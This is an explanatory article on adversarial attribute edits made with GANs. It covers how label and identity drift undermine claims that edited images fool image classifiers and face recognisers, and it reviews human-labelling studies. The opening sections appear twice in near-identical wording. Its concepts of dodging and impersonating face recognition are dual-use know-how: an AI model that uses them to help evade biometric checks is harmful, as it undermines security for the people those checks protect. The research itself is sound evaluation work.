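# When Attribute Edits Change the True Label: Entanglement, Identity Drift and Class Drift in Generative Adversarial Edits

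## What makes an attribute edit adversarial

An attribute edit uses a generative model to change one nameable property of an image, such as a person's age or the material of a chair, and should leave everything else unchanged. Researchers use attribute edits to find mistakes in image classifiers and face recognition systems. If people still see the same object or person after the edit, but the model under test (the attacked model) gives a different answer, the edited image is an adversarial example, an input built to make a model fail.

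Luevano, Korshunov and Marcel (2025), in *Identity-Preserving Aging and De-Aging of Faces in the StyleGAN Latent Space*, took photographs of people of known age, made each face older or younger in steps, and used two face recognition models to test whether the result still matched the original. The share of matches fell as the steps grew. Suppose a photograph of a thirty-year-old woman, edited to make her look seventy, no longer matches the original. The recogniser may have erred, if anyone who knew her would still recognise her. Or the generator may have drawn a different woman, in which case the recogniser was right to reject the match. The output is "no match" in both cases, but the edited picture is an adversarial example only if the recogniser erred.

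A second recogniser does not settle whether an edited face still shows the same person. At the point where three quarters of the faces still matched, EdgeFace-S accepted children's faces edited to look as young as two and as old as thirty, and it accepted a wider range of ages than IResNet50 in every age group. So on some pictures one model found a match and the other did not, which means at least one was wrong, but we can't tell which from the outputs alone.

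Whether an attribute edit is adversarial depends on the image's true label, which is the class or identity that informed human observers would give it, regardless of any model's output. Class drift occurs when an edit unintentionally changes what an object is, and identity drift occurs when an edit unintentionally changes who a face appears to be.

### How a generator makes the edit

Many of the generators in this literature are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image came from the training data or from the generator. In the basic design, users cannot choose what the generator draws. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (Mirza and Osindero, 2014) added a class label to the input of both networks, so that the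 generator drew the handwritten digit the label named. A generative model that takes a class or attribute value as input, in addition to noise or a source image, is called a conditional generator.

For editing, the source image matters more than the noise. *StarGAN* (Choi et al., 2017) trains a generator G that takes a photograph x and a target label c, such as "blond" or "old", and returns an edited photograph G(x, c). The training objective rewards the generator when the discriminator classifies the result as real and when a classifier assigns it the target label. Choi and colleagues point out that these two rewards do not guarantee that the rest of the picture is preserved. They therefore add a reconstruction term, which sends the edited picture back through the generator with its original label c′ and penalises the difference from the source, ‖x − G(G(x, c), c′)‖₁. This term compares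 the source with the reconstruction, not with the edited picture. An aged face that retains enough traces for the generator to undo the ageing could satisfy it even if people took that face for somebody else.

The other way to make an edit needs no label input. A latent code is the vector from which a generator makes an image, and small movements of the code produce gradual changes in the picture. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, generated 500,000 faces and scored each one for attributes such as age with a separate classifier. For each attribute they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and the 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and fitted a flat boundary between the codes of the two groups. The unit vector n perpendicular to that boundary is a latent direction, along which the attribute changes. The edit is then an addition:

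z_edit = z + αn

Here z is the original code, and the number α sets how far the edit goes and whether it adds or removes the attribute.

Editing a real photograph this way first requires GAN inversion, which means finding a code from which the generator reproduces the photograph. Luevano and colleagues did this with StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator, and then fitted a single age direction on 1,336 images. Inversion itself can change the image. When they reproduced the photographs without ageing them, an age-estimation model rated the copies younger than the originals.

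### How a face recogniser decides

An image classifier picks one class from a fixed list. A face recogniser used for verification takes two pictures and outputs "match" or "no match". It first turns each face into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers that should be similar for two pictures of one person and dissimilar for pictures of two people. The identity score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings a and b, that is, the cosine of the angle between them:

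cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as they turn apart.

A standard way to train such a network is *ArcFace* (2018). During training, the network classifies faces by person, and ArcFace adds a fixed margin to the angle between each embedding and the centre of that person's class. This makes the network group embeddings of the same person more tightly than plain classification would. After training, developers discard the classifying layer and keep the part that produces embeddings. *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale* (2026) describes this procedure for ArcFace applied to heartbeat recordings.

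The match threshold T is the identity score above which the recogniser outputs "match". The *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) from NIST, the US standards institute, writes two error rates as functions of T. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above T, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of one person that score below it. Raising T lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), Patrick Grother of NIST illustrated this trade-off with a phone. Failing to recognise the owner is a nuisance because the owner has to try again, while a high false match rate makes the phone insecure. Operators therefore often fix a tolerable false match rate and derive T from it. Some researchers instead use the value of T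 that gives the highest accuracy on a validation set, as *Robustness Analysis of Face Obscuration* (2019) describes.

Whether an attribute edit fools a face recogniser depends on the recogniser's match threshold. The same aged face, with a score of 0.35 against its original, fools a recogniser when the threshold is 0.4 but not when it is 0.3. Trying to make the recogniser miss the match between a face and its owner is called dodging, and trying to make it match the face with a chosen other person is called impersonation. Many studies use the identity score from a separate recogniser, the judge model, to confirm that the edit left the person's identity intact, but this check is only as reliable as that score.

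### A definition in three conditions

The classic adversarial example adds a change so small, by some measure of pixel distance, that it presumably cannot alter what the picture shows. Dyeing somebody's hair changes thousands of pixels a great deal, so that guarantee is gone. An image that a model misclassifies, whose true label is intact, and whose change no pixel distance bounds is an unrestricted adversarial example. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing such images on human observers, turned the idea into conditions that a study can check. They start from an image x with exactly one correct label, which the attacked model f gets right. The edited image x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

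1. The label that human annotators most often give to x′ is the label they most often give to x.
2. The model's output f(x′) differs from that label.
3. People do not rate edited images as more modified, or less, than the originals by more than a tolerance Δ, on average.

Raters use a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and Fazlija and colleagues set Δ at 0.2 points. None of the six attacks in their study stayed within Δ.

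Requiring a single correct label prevents an attacker from counting a switch between two correct answers as a success. If a photograph shows a desk with a laptop and a mug, for example, both "laptop" and "mug" are correct, so a classifier that changes from one to the other is right both times. Requiring the classifier f to label the original image correctly prevents an attacker from counting an unchanged image that f already misclassifies.

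Two of the conditions are less strict than they look. Condition 1 uses the most common label, so an object that 95% of annotators called a chair before the edit and 51% call a chair afterwards has kept its label, even if nearly half now see a stool. Condition 3 concerns averages, so it applies to an attack's output as a whole and cannot be used to judge a single image. It also compares the edited images with the source images, which may themselves be flawed. Many photographs in ImageNet, the standard collection for object classification, are old, badly lit or low-resolution, and edited images with the same flaws meet the condition.

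Fazlija and colleagues wrote the definition with object classes in mind, and it fits faces less well. An annotator can say that a picture shows a lizard, but can seldom name a stranger. For faces, the annotator therefore has to check condition 1 by judging whether two pictures show the same person.

### Four outcomes of an edit

An edit may or may not change the true label, and it may or may not change the model's output. If the model was right about the original, there are four possible outcomes, shown here for the woman whom a generator aged to seventy.

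| | Output stays "match" | Output changes to "no match" |
|---|---|---|
| **True label kept** (the picture still shows her) | Correct | Error: excessive sensitivity |
| **True label changed** (the picture shows someone else) | Error: excessive invariance | Correct |

The names of the two errors come from Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They compare the model with an oracle, such as a human judge, and call an image change "semantic" if it alters the oracle's label and "nuisance" if it does not. A model is too sensitive if it reacts to nuisance changes and too invariant if it fails to react to semantic ones.

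Excessive invariance gets less attention. To demonstrate it, they built a classifier that can run backwards, combined the class scores from one image with all the remaining internal values from another, and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same scores as the first across all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

The bottom right cell matters most for attribute edits. If the generator has drawn another woman, "no match" is the right answer. With only two possible outputs, the classifier's answer in this cell is always right. A classifier with many classes can still be wrong there. For example, an edit might turn a chair into a stool and the classifier might output "table". Jacobsen and colleagues' 2018 definition would count that as an adversarial example, because it requires only that the output changed and is wrong for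 the new image. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, also required that the oracle's label stay the same, which excludes this case.

A study that counts every changed output as a successful attack adds together the two cells in the right-hand column and overstates how often the model fails. It also misses failures in the left-hand column. If the edit has turned the face into someone else's and the recogniser still outputs "match", the study counts this false match as an attack the model withstood.

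The 2019 paper also gives a reason to doubt that small changes preserve the true label. It altered images of handwritten digits within the usual pixel limits, aiming to make people read a different digit. People agreed that the digit had changed in 55% of cases when the limit was on the number of altered pixels (about 26 on average, out of 784), and in 21% when it was on the size of the change at each pixel. Classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable to these edits than classifiers without that training. I think using attribute edits as training data carries a similar risk, because faces that have drifted to another identity but keep the old name would teach a recogniser to treat two people as one.

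## What makes an attribute edit adversarial

An attribute edit uses a generative model to change one nameable property of an image, such as a person's age or the material of a chair, and should leave everything else unchanged. Researchers use these edits to find mistakes in image classifiers and face recognition systems. If people still see the same object or person after the edit but the attacked model's output changes, the edited image is an adversarial example, meaning an input built to make a model fail.

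An edited face is an adversarial example only if it still shows the same person and the recogniser wrongly rejects it. In *Identity-Preserving Aging and De-Aging of Faces in the StyleGAN Latent Space*, Luevano, Korshunov and Marcel (2025) took photographs of people of known age, made each face older or younger in steps, and used two face recognition models to test whether the result still matched the original. The share of matches fell as the steps grew. Suppose a photograph of a thirty-year-old woman no longer matches the original after she is aged to seventy. The recogniser may have erred, and anyone who knew her would still recognise her. Or the generator may have drawn a different woman, and the recogniser was right to reject her. The output is "no match" in both cases, so it can't show whether the picture is adversarial.

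Using a second face recogniser does not settle whether an edited face still shows the same person. At the point where three quarters of the faces still matched, EdgeFace-S accepted children's faces edited to look as young as two and as old as thirty, and its range was wider than IResNet50's in every age group. The two models therefore disagreed on some pictures. At least one was wrong in each case, and their outputs alone don't show which.

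Whether an attribute edit is adversarial depends on the true label, which is the class or identity that informed human observers would give the image, regardless of any model's output. An edit causes class drift if it unintentionally changes what an object is, and identity drift if it unintentionally changes who a face appears to be.

### How a generator makes the edit

Many of the generators in this literature are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image came from the training data or from the generator. The basic design gives users no control over which image it produces. In *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, Mirza and Osindero (2014) also fed a class label to both networks, and their generator then drew the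 handwritten digit that the label named. Their model is a conditional generator, which is a generative model that takes a class or attribute value as input in addition to noise or a source image.

For editing, the source image matters more than the noise. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2017) trained the generator G in *StarGAN* to take a photograph x and a target label c, such as "blond" or "old", and return an edited photograph G(x, c). Their training objective rewards the generator when the discriminator classifies the result as a real photograph and when a classifier assigns it the target label. Choi and colleagues point out that these two rewards do not guarantee that the rest of the picture is preserved, so they add a reconstruction term. It sends the edited picture back through the generator with its original label c′ and penalises the difference from the source, ‖x − G(G(x, c), c′)‖₁.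 Because this term never compares the source with the edited picture directly, an aged face that retains enough traces for the generator to undo the ageing could satisfy it even if people took that face for somebody else.

The other way to make an edit needs no label input. A latent code is the vector from which a generator makes an image, and small movements of the code produce gradual changes in the picture. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, generated 500,000 faces and scored each one for attributes such as age with a separate classifier. For each attribute they drew on the 10,000 highest-scoring and the 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and fitted a flat boundary between the codes of the two groups. The unit vector n perpendicular to that boundary is a latent direction, along which the attribute changes. The edit is then an addition:

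z_edit = z + αn

Here z is the original code, and the number α sets how far the edit goes and whether it adds or removes the attribute.

Editing a real photograph this way first requires GAN inversion, which means finding a code from which the generator reproduces the photograph. Luevano and colleagues did this with StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator, and then fitted a single age direction on 1,336 images. Inversion itself changed the images, since an age-estimation model rated the copies as younger even when they applied no ageing.

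### How a face recogniser decides

An image classifier picks one class from a fixed list. A face recogniser used for verification takes two pictures and outputs "match" or "no match". It first turns each face into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers that should be similar for two pictures of one person and dissimilar for pictures of two people. The identity score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings a and b, that is, the cosine of the angle between them:

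cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as they turn apart.

*ArcFace* (2018) is a standard way to train such a network. The network learns to classify faces by person, and the method adds a fixed margin to the angle between an embedding and the centre of its own person's class. This penalty makes the network group pictures of one person more tightly than plain classification would. After training, developers discard the classifying layer and keep the part that produces embeddings. *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale* (2026) describes this procedure for ArcFace applied to heartbeat recordings.

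The match threshold T is the identity score above which the recogniser outputs "match". *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), from the US standards institute NIST, writes two error rates as functions of T. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above T, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that score below it. Raising T lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), Patrick Grother of NIST illustrated this trade-off with a phone, where a false non-match is a nuisance because the owner has to try again, while a high false match rate makes the phone insecure. Operators therefore often choose a tolerable false match rate and derive T from it. Some researchers instead use the T that gives the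 highest accuracy on a validation set, as *Robustness Analysis of Face Obscuration* (2019) describes.

Whether an attribute edit is adversarial can depend on the recogniser's threshold. If an aged face has a similarity score of 0.35 against its original, it fools a recogniser with a threshold of 0.4 but not the same recogniser with a threshold of 0.3. Attackers may want the recogniser to miss the match between a face and its owner, which is called dodging, or to match the face to a chosen other person, which is called impersonation. Researchers often use a separate recogniser, the judge model, to check that the edit preserved the person's identity, but this check is only as reliable as the judge's identity score.

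### A definition in three conditions

The classic adversarial example adds a change so small, by some measure of pixel distance, that it presumably cannot alter what the picture shows. Recolouring somebody's hair changes thousands of pixels a great deal, so that guarantee is gone. An image that a model misclassifies, whose true label is intact, and whose change no pixel distance bounds is an unrestricted adversarial example. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing such images on human observers, turned the idea into conditions that a researcher can check. They start from an image x with exactly one correct label, which the attacked model f gets right. The edited image x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

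1. The label that human annotators most often give to x′ is the label they most often give to x.
2. The model's output f(x′) differs from that label.
3. On average, people's ratings of how modified the edited images look stay within a tolerance Δ of their ratings of the originals.

Raters use a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and Fazlija and colleagues set Δ at 0.2 points. None of the six attacks in their study stayed within that limit.

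Requiring a single correct label prevents an attacker from counting a switch between two correct answers as a success. For example, in a photograph of a desk with a laptop and a mug on it, both "laptop" and "mug" are correct, so a classifier that changes from one to the other is right both times. The classifier f must also get the original right, because otherwise an attacker could count an unchanged image that f already misclassifies as a success.

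Conditions 1 and 3 are less strict than they look. Condition 1 uses the most common label, so an object that 95% of annotators called a chair before the edit and 51% call a chair afterwards has kept its label, even if nearly half of them now see a stool. Condition 3 concerns averages, so it describes an attack's output as a whole and not any single image. It also judges edited images against the source images, which may themselves be flawed. Many photographs in ImageNet, the standard dataset for object classification, are old, badly lit or low-resolution, and an edited image with the same flaws passes.

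Fazlija and colleagues tested the definition on object classes, and it fits faces less neatly. An annotator can say that a picture shows a lizard but can seldom name a stranger. For faces, annotators therefore have to check condition 1 by judging whether two pictures show the same person.

### Four outcomes of an edit

An edit can keep or change the true label, and the model's output can stay the same or change. If the model was right about the original, there are four possible outcomes, illustrated here with the woman whom a generator aged to seventy.

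| | Output stays "match" | Output changes to "no match" |
|---|---|---|
| True label kept (the picture still shows her) | Correct | Error: excessive sensitivity |
| True label changed (the picture shows someone else) | Error: excessive invariance | Correct |

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) named the two errors in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They compare the model with an oracle, such as a human judge, and call a change to an image "semantic" if it alters the oracle's label and "nuisance" if it does not. A model is too sensitive if it reacts to nuisance changes and too invariant if it fails to react to semantic ones.

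Excessive invariance had received less attention. To demonstrate it, they built a classifier that can be run in reverse, combined the class scores from one image with all the remaining internal values from another, and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same scores as the first across all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

For attribute edits, the bottom right cell matters most. If the generator has drawn another woman, "no match" is the right answer. A classifier with only two possible outputs is always right in that cell, but one with many classes can still be wrong. For example, if an edit turns a chair into a stool and the classifier outputs "table", the output has changed, but to the wrong class. Jacobsen and colleagues' 2018 definition would count this as an adversarial example, because it requires only that the output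 changed and is wrong for the new image. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) also requires that the oracle's label stay the same, which excludes this case.

Researchers who count every changed output as a successful attack combine the two cells of the right-hand column and overstate how often the model fails. They also understate its failures in the left-hand column. When the face has become someone else's and the recogniser still outputs "match", they record that the model withstood the attack, although it made a false match.

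The 2019 experiments also give reason to doubt that small changes are safe. Jacobsen and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits within the usual pixel limits, aiming to change the digit that people would read. They succeeded in 55% of cases when the limit applied to the number of altered pixels (about 26 of 784 on average), and in 21% when it applied to the size of the change at each pixel. Classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable to these edits than classifiers without that training. Something similar could happen to a face recogniser trained on attribute edits, because faces that have drifted to another identity but still carry the old name would push it towards treating two people as one.

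### Realism, class and person

Studies of edited images often fail to separate whether an image looks real, whether it shows the same class, and whether it shows the same person. When an edit ages a woman's face, the result can look like an ordinary photograph of a woman but show a different woman. A lizard that a colour attack has turned violet may look fake to everyone but is still a lizard. Observers' ratings of the aged face as real are therefore not evidence that its identity is unchanged. The generator's training doesn't provide that evidence either, because the discriminator rewards realism and the classifier rewards the target attribute.

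"The same person" also has more than one meaning. Nickabadi, Saeedi Fard and colleagues (2022), in *A comprehensive survey on semantic facial attribute editing using generative adversarial networks*, list age, gender, hair colour and beards among the attributes that determine identity, and they assume that changing any of them alters it. They do not include smiles, head pose or glasses. Under their definition, every aged face is a new identity, so no ageing edit could be adversarial against a face recogniser. In the everyday sense, people remain the same person as they age or change their hair, and Luevano and colleagues assume this sense when they look for identity-preserving ageing. Most of the disagreement is over words, but a researcher who asks human raters whether an edited face shows the same person has to choose one meaning, because the answers will differ.

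### Why generators change more than the edit calls for

Attribute entanglement is the tendency of a generator to change other attributes when somebody edits one. One cause is correlation in the training data, which the generator reproduces. In its training photographs, older people, especially older men, are more likely to wear glasses, so the latent direction for age points partly towards glasses and partly towards "male". Shen and colleagues model the score of an attribute as proportional to n · z, so a step of size α along the age direction n₁ shifts the score of an attribute with direction n₂ in proportion to α(n₁ · n₂). The shift is zero only if the directions are perpendicular. These correlations depend on who collected the pictures. For example, smiling is correlated with gender in one standard face dataset but not in another. Conditional generators can learn such correlations too.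 If most training faces labelled "old" wear glasses, adding glasses helps the generator satisfy both the discriminator and the classifier.

Other links are biological, and better data would not remove them. A balanced dataset could separate age from glasses, but not from wrinkles, greying hair or changes in face shape, because these make a face look old. People also recognise one another by some of these features. When Luevano and colleagues sorted the components of StyleGAN2's latent codes by their importance for age and for identity, they needed a separate group for components that mattered to both.

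The size of the edit is the remaining cause. Shen and colleagues found that faces changed as intended while the code stayed near the attribute boundary, but further out they no longer looked like the same person. They calculated that a randomly drawn code of 512 numbers has less than a one-in-a-million chance of lying more than 5 units from a given boundary, so a long step takes the generator to codes it was almost never trained on. Unintended changes to other attributes also grow with the step size α. An attacker whose small step does not fool the recogniser will be inclined to try a larger one, which is also more likely to produce a different person.

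## Asking people which class a generated image shows

The most direct way to check whether an image still matches its label is to ask people what they see in it. Several groups that generate adversarial images have done this with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Their results show how often a generator fails to produce the intended class.

### Searching a generator for pictures that fool a classifier

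In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) trained a conditional generator on labelled images, then searched its latent codes for images that a classifier misclassifies. Because these images are not edited from a source image, they have no original label to preserve. The class requested from the generator serves as the intended label, which is correct if people see that class in the image.

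Their generator g(z, y) takes a latent code z and a class y. It belongs to a type called the auxiliary classifier GAN, in which a further network, the auxiliary classifier c, learns to name the class of an image. Training rewards the generator when c assigns its picture the requested class. Suppose an attacker wants the attacked model f to read a 3 as an 8. The search starts from a random code z⁰ and adjusts z to minimise

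L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights, the source class is 3 and the target class is 8. The terms are:

- L₀ = −log f(y_target | g(z, y_source)), which falls as f becomes more confident that the picture shows an 8.
- L₁ = (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0), a penalty on each of the m numbers in the code that moves more than ε from its starting value. Without it, the search might end at the same picture every time.
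- L₂ = −log c(y_source | g(z, y_source)), which falls as the auxiliary classifier becomes more confident that the picture shows a 3.

Neither the class input nor L₂ guarantees that a person would see a 3. The generator learned what the input "3" means imperfectly, from its training rewards. A search for misclassified pictures therefore also finds the generator's mistakes. If the generator draws the wrong digit in 20 of 1,000 pictures and f misreads 20 of the rest, the output of f differs from the requested class in about 40 pictures, and f is right in half of those.

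The auxiliary classifier does not solve this, because it is a neural network that can be wrong too. Minimising L₀ and L₂ together finds pictures that f classifies as 8 and c classifies as 3. One classifier must be wrong, but the loss is equally low whichever one it is. Song and colleagues hoped that c would make different mistakes from f, which would help only if c were usually right when the two disagree. They also set λ₂ to zero in every attack on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, so the auxiliary classifier did not affect the search there. They used it for house numbers and faces, but no pair of runs isolates its effect.

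They do offer a theoretical reason to blame the classifier more often than the generator. For a random linear map from m inputs to n outputs, with independent weights no larger than K, they bound the average change in an output when each input moves by at most ε. With probability 1 − δ, the change is at most

εKm + 4εK √(m(m log 2 + log(1/δ)) / n)

The bound is lower for maps with few inputs and many outputs. A generator turns a short code into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores, so a small change in z should change the generator's output less than a small change in an image changes the classifier's scores. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved this for nonlinear networks, and the weights of a trained network are hardly independent. The bound also averages over pixels, so it can be low even when a few dark pixels turn a 3 into an 8.

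### What the workers answered

The better evidence comes from asking people. Song and colleagues showed each picture to five workers, who had a button for every possible label and an "N/A" button for pictures that did not look legitimate or belonged to no class. They took the majority answer as the true label. On real MNIST digits, the majority answer was correct 99.6% of the time.

Their attack keeps only pictures that already fool the classifier, so the "success rates" they report are the share of those pictures that people assigned to the requested class. People did not assign the rest to that class. All the attacked models were defended against small pixel changes. Two had a mathematical guarantee that, for most digits, no change below a set size could alter their answer, and the others had been trained on adversarial examples.

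| Images | Attacked model | Pictures made | Kept the requested class | Lost it (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Certified, by Raghunathan and colleagues | 10,000 | 86.6% | 1,340 |
| MNIST digits | Certified, by Kolter and Wong | 10,000 | 88.8% | 1,120 |
| MNIST digits | Adversarially trained | 9,000 | 85.2% | 1,330 |
| SVHN house numbers | Adversarially trained | 9,000 | 84.2% | 1,420 |
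| CelebA faces, female or male | Adversarially trained | 200 | 91.1% | 18 |

The rates vary widely between classes. Against the two certified models, workers saw a 1 in only 48.3% and 57.3% of the pictures requested as a 1, while more than 96% of the 8s kept their class. The 1s account for nearly two fifths of the pictures that lost their class in both experiments. A 1 is a single stroke, so the generator probably can't vary it much without drawing something else.

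A classifier can also be wrong about a picture that has lost its class, as with the chair that became a stool. The paper's definition includes such pictures because it requires only that the model's label differ from the human label. The reported rates leave them out, so they are a conservative count of the classifier's errors.

Majority voting corrects most careless mistakes, but it does not remove real ambiguity. If each worker independently has a 90% chance of giving the right answer, a majority of five is right 99% of the time. But if 60% of people would read a picture as a 1 and 40% as a 7, a majority of five workers will call it a 1 about 68% of the time. The study will then count an answer of "7" as the classifier's error, although two in five people would give the same answer. Ambiguous pictures seem to have been common, since all five workers agreed on only about 40% to 55% of the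 pictures, depending on the dataset.

Replacing the workers with another classifier would be cheaper. Song and colleagues did not try this, but one of their experiments suggests what would have happened. They gave other models the MNIST pictures that workers had accepted. An ordinary image classifier got 92.7% right, and 73.8% on a variant of the attack that also adds limited pixel noise. If it had replaced the workers, it would have rejected about 7% of the valid pictures in the first case and 26% in the second.

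### When the generator draws the target class

An attacker can also retrain the generator. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, took a trained conditional GAN and continued its training with an extra term that rewards pictures the attacked model gets wrong. For a chosen target class t, the term is

max_{c≠t} f(x)_c − f(x)_t

where f(x)_c is the model's score for class c. It becomes negative once t has the highest score.

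The requested class does not appear in this formula. If the requested class is 3 and the target is 8, the generator can satisfy the term by drawing a good 8. The classifier then correctly labels the image 8, but a program that compares this label with the requested class records a successful attack. The untargeted version does contain the requested class, but the generator can satisfy it equally well by drawing any other digit.

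The GAN's discriminator and auxiliary classifier discourage this shortcut, since they still reward pictures of the requested class. But this goal conflicts with the adversarial one. When Dunn and colleagues trained on both from the start, the two terms came to push the generator in almost exactly opposite directions. The adversarial term dominated, and the share of misclassified pictures rose to nearly 100%, but the pictures became visibly unrealistic, and they warn that the correct label may change. They fixed this by starting from an already trained generator and applying the adversarial term at only one training step in ten, on average.

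They therefore counted a success only if the classifier gave the wrong answer and human judges gave the requested class. By that count, 80% of the untargeted pictures that fooled Kolter and Wong's certified model were successes, as were 90% of those that fooled an ordinary classifier. The 80% is not directly comparable with the 88.8% that Song and colleagues achieved against the same certified model. Dunn and colleagues describe 100 judges for each pair of requested and target class and no majority vote, so one careless answer could make a picture count as having lost its requested class.

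To measure how many of the generator's own mistakes a simple filter collects, they took pictures from the generator before its adversarial training and kept only those the certified model misclassified. People saw the requested class in 66% of the untargeted pictures and 58% of the targeted ones, compared with 80% for both after adversarial training. The share probably rose because adversarial training made genuine classifier errors much more common, so the generator's mistakes became a smaller part of the total.

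Dunn and colleagues collected human labels only for MNIST, and only for some of the models they attacked. Two of their ImageNet results therefore rest on the classifier's output alone. Their method fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time within 40 training steps. In targeted attacks, a standard automatic score of image quality typically fell from 70 to 12, which makes it doubtful that every image still showed its intended class.

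They also tested a defence, retraining an MNIST classifier on 80,000 generated pictures per round. Each time, a freshly tuned generator fooled it again, on more than 80% of pictures in the early rounds. They used a stronger adversarial setting here than the one the human judges had checked. If a fifth or more of the pictures did not show the requested digit, the classifier was trained partly on wrong labels, and some of the generator's counted successes were pictures of other digits. The attack may well defeat this defence, but the 80% is not a reliable rate of true errors.

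Leaving human judgment out of an evaluation can greatly change the measured success rate. Dunn and colleagues cite an earlier attack on MNIST by Sharif and colleagues, in which the success rate fell from 8.34% to 0.83% when they kept only digits that people were likely to understand.

### Changing the style of a room

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) came closer to attribute edits in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. They used StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2, in which style variables control the general look of a picture and noise variables control fine detail. In a generator trained on bedrooms, the style variables in the top layers set the camera's viewpoint, those in the middle layers select the furniture, and those in the bottom layers set colours and materials.

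The attack starts with a finished picture and changes its style or noise variables in small steps. Each step adjusts them to raise the classifier's probability for the class that originally had the lowest probability. The attack stops as soon as the classifier's prediction changes. In untargeted attacks on LSUN, a collection of scene and object images, this took about seven steps for style and four for noise.

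The label check used 2,400 style-based and 2,400 noise-based pictures, with 200 of each kind for each of ten scene classes, cars and cats. Three workers labelled each picture, and the majority vote matched the intended label for 98.7% of the style-based pictures and 99.7% of the noise-based ones, leaving about 31 and 7 mismatches respectively. Noise barely changes what is in the picture. A style change can alter the colours and viewpoint and add or remove objects, and in a few cases workers could not recognise the resulting picture or took it for another class.

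These rates are much higher than those for generated digits, but the test was also easier. A bedroom with a different bed, seen from another angle, is still a bedroom, and an edit would have to replace most of the room before people called it something else. The labels were coarse too. Poursaeed and colleagues used a classifier trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes to attack the pictures of cars and cats. Those classes separate many kinds of car and cat, but the workers only had to say "car" or "cat". When the researchers tested a certified ImageNet model, they grouped all the relevant classes together, which is the fair way to score it. The workers' labels still can't show whether an edit has turned one kind of car into another.

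How hard the attacked model is to fool probably matters as well. The LSUN classifier had no special defence, so a few small steps were enough to fool it. The digit classifiers in the first study were all defended, and Dunn and colleagues' pictures kept their class less often against a certified model than against an ordinary one. An attacker has to make larger changes to fool a more robust model, and larger changes are more likely to change the class the picture shows.

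Poursaeed and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorts faces into female and male, but they report no human labels for those pictures. They observe that some of the women's faces became more masculine and that some men lost their beards. If people now see one of these women as a man, the classifier's answer "male" is correct. Workers can judge gender, and in the CelebA experiment by Song and colleagues, about 9% of the faces did not keep their gender.

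Wrong labels may also explain why training on some generated pictures lowers a classifier's accuracy. Poursaeed and colleagues found that training on their own generated pictures raised the LSUN classifier's accuracy on ordinary images from 88.9% to 89.5%. Training on pictures made by the 2018 method lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 1.4 points on MNIST, SVHN and CelebA. They attribute this to the older pictures being less like real photographs, but between 9% and 16% of those pictures also did not show the intended class.

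### Rating how modified an image looks

In a separate test, Poursaeed and colleagues asked workers whether pictures were real or generated. The workers called only 70.8% of the style-based pictures real, although 98.7% of such pictures had kept their class. They called only 74.7% of even the unattacked StyleGAN pictures real.

The SCOOTER study tested whether edited images look unmodified, the last of the three conditions for an unrestricted adversarial example. Fazlija and colleagues recruited 346 participants who had passed tests of colour vision, comprehension and attention. Each participant rated 50 unmodified ImageNet photographs and 50 images from one attack on the five-point scale, where higher scores mean the image looks more real.

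Three of the attacks change colours, and three use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, and is a different attack from SemanticAdv, which edits faces. The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 image classifier that had been trained to resist small pixel changes.

| Attack | Method | Fooled the model | Mean rating, edited | Mean rating, originals | GPT-4o's mean rating, edited |
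|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | −0.91 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | −1.41 |
| NCF | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | −1.50 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | −1.51 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | +0.50 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | −0.63 |

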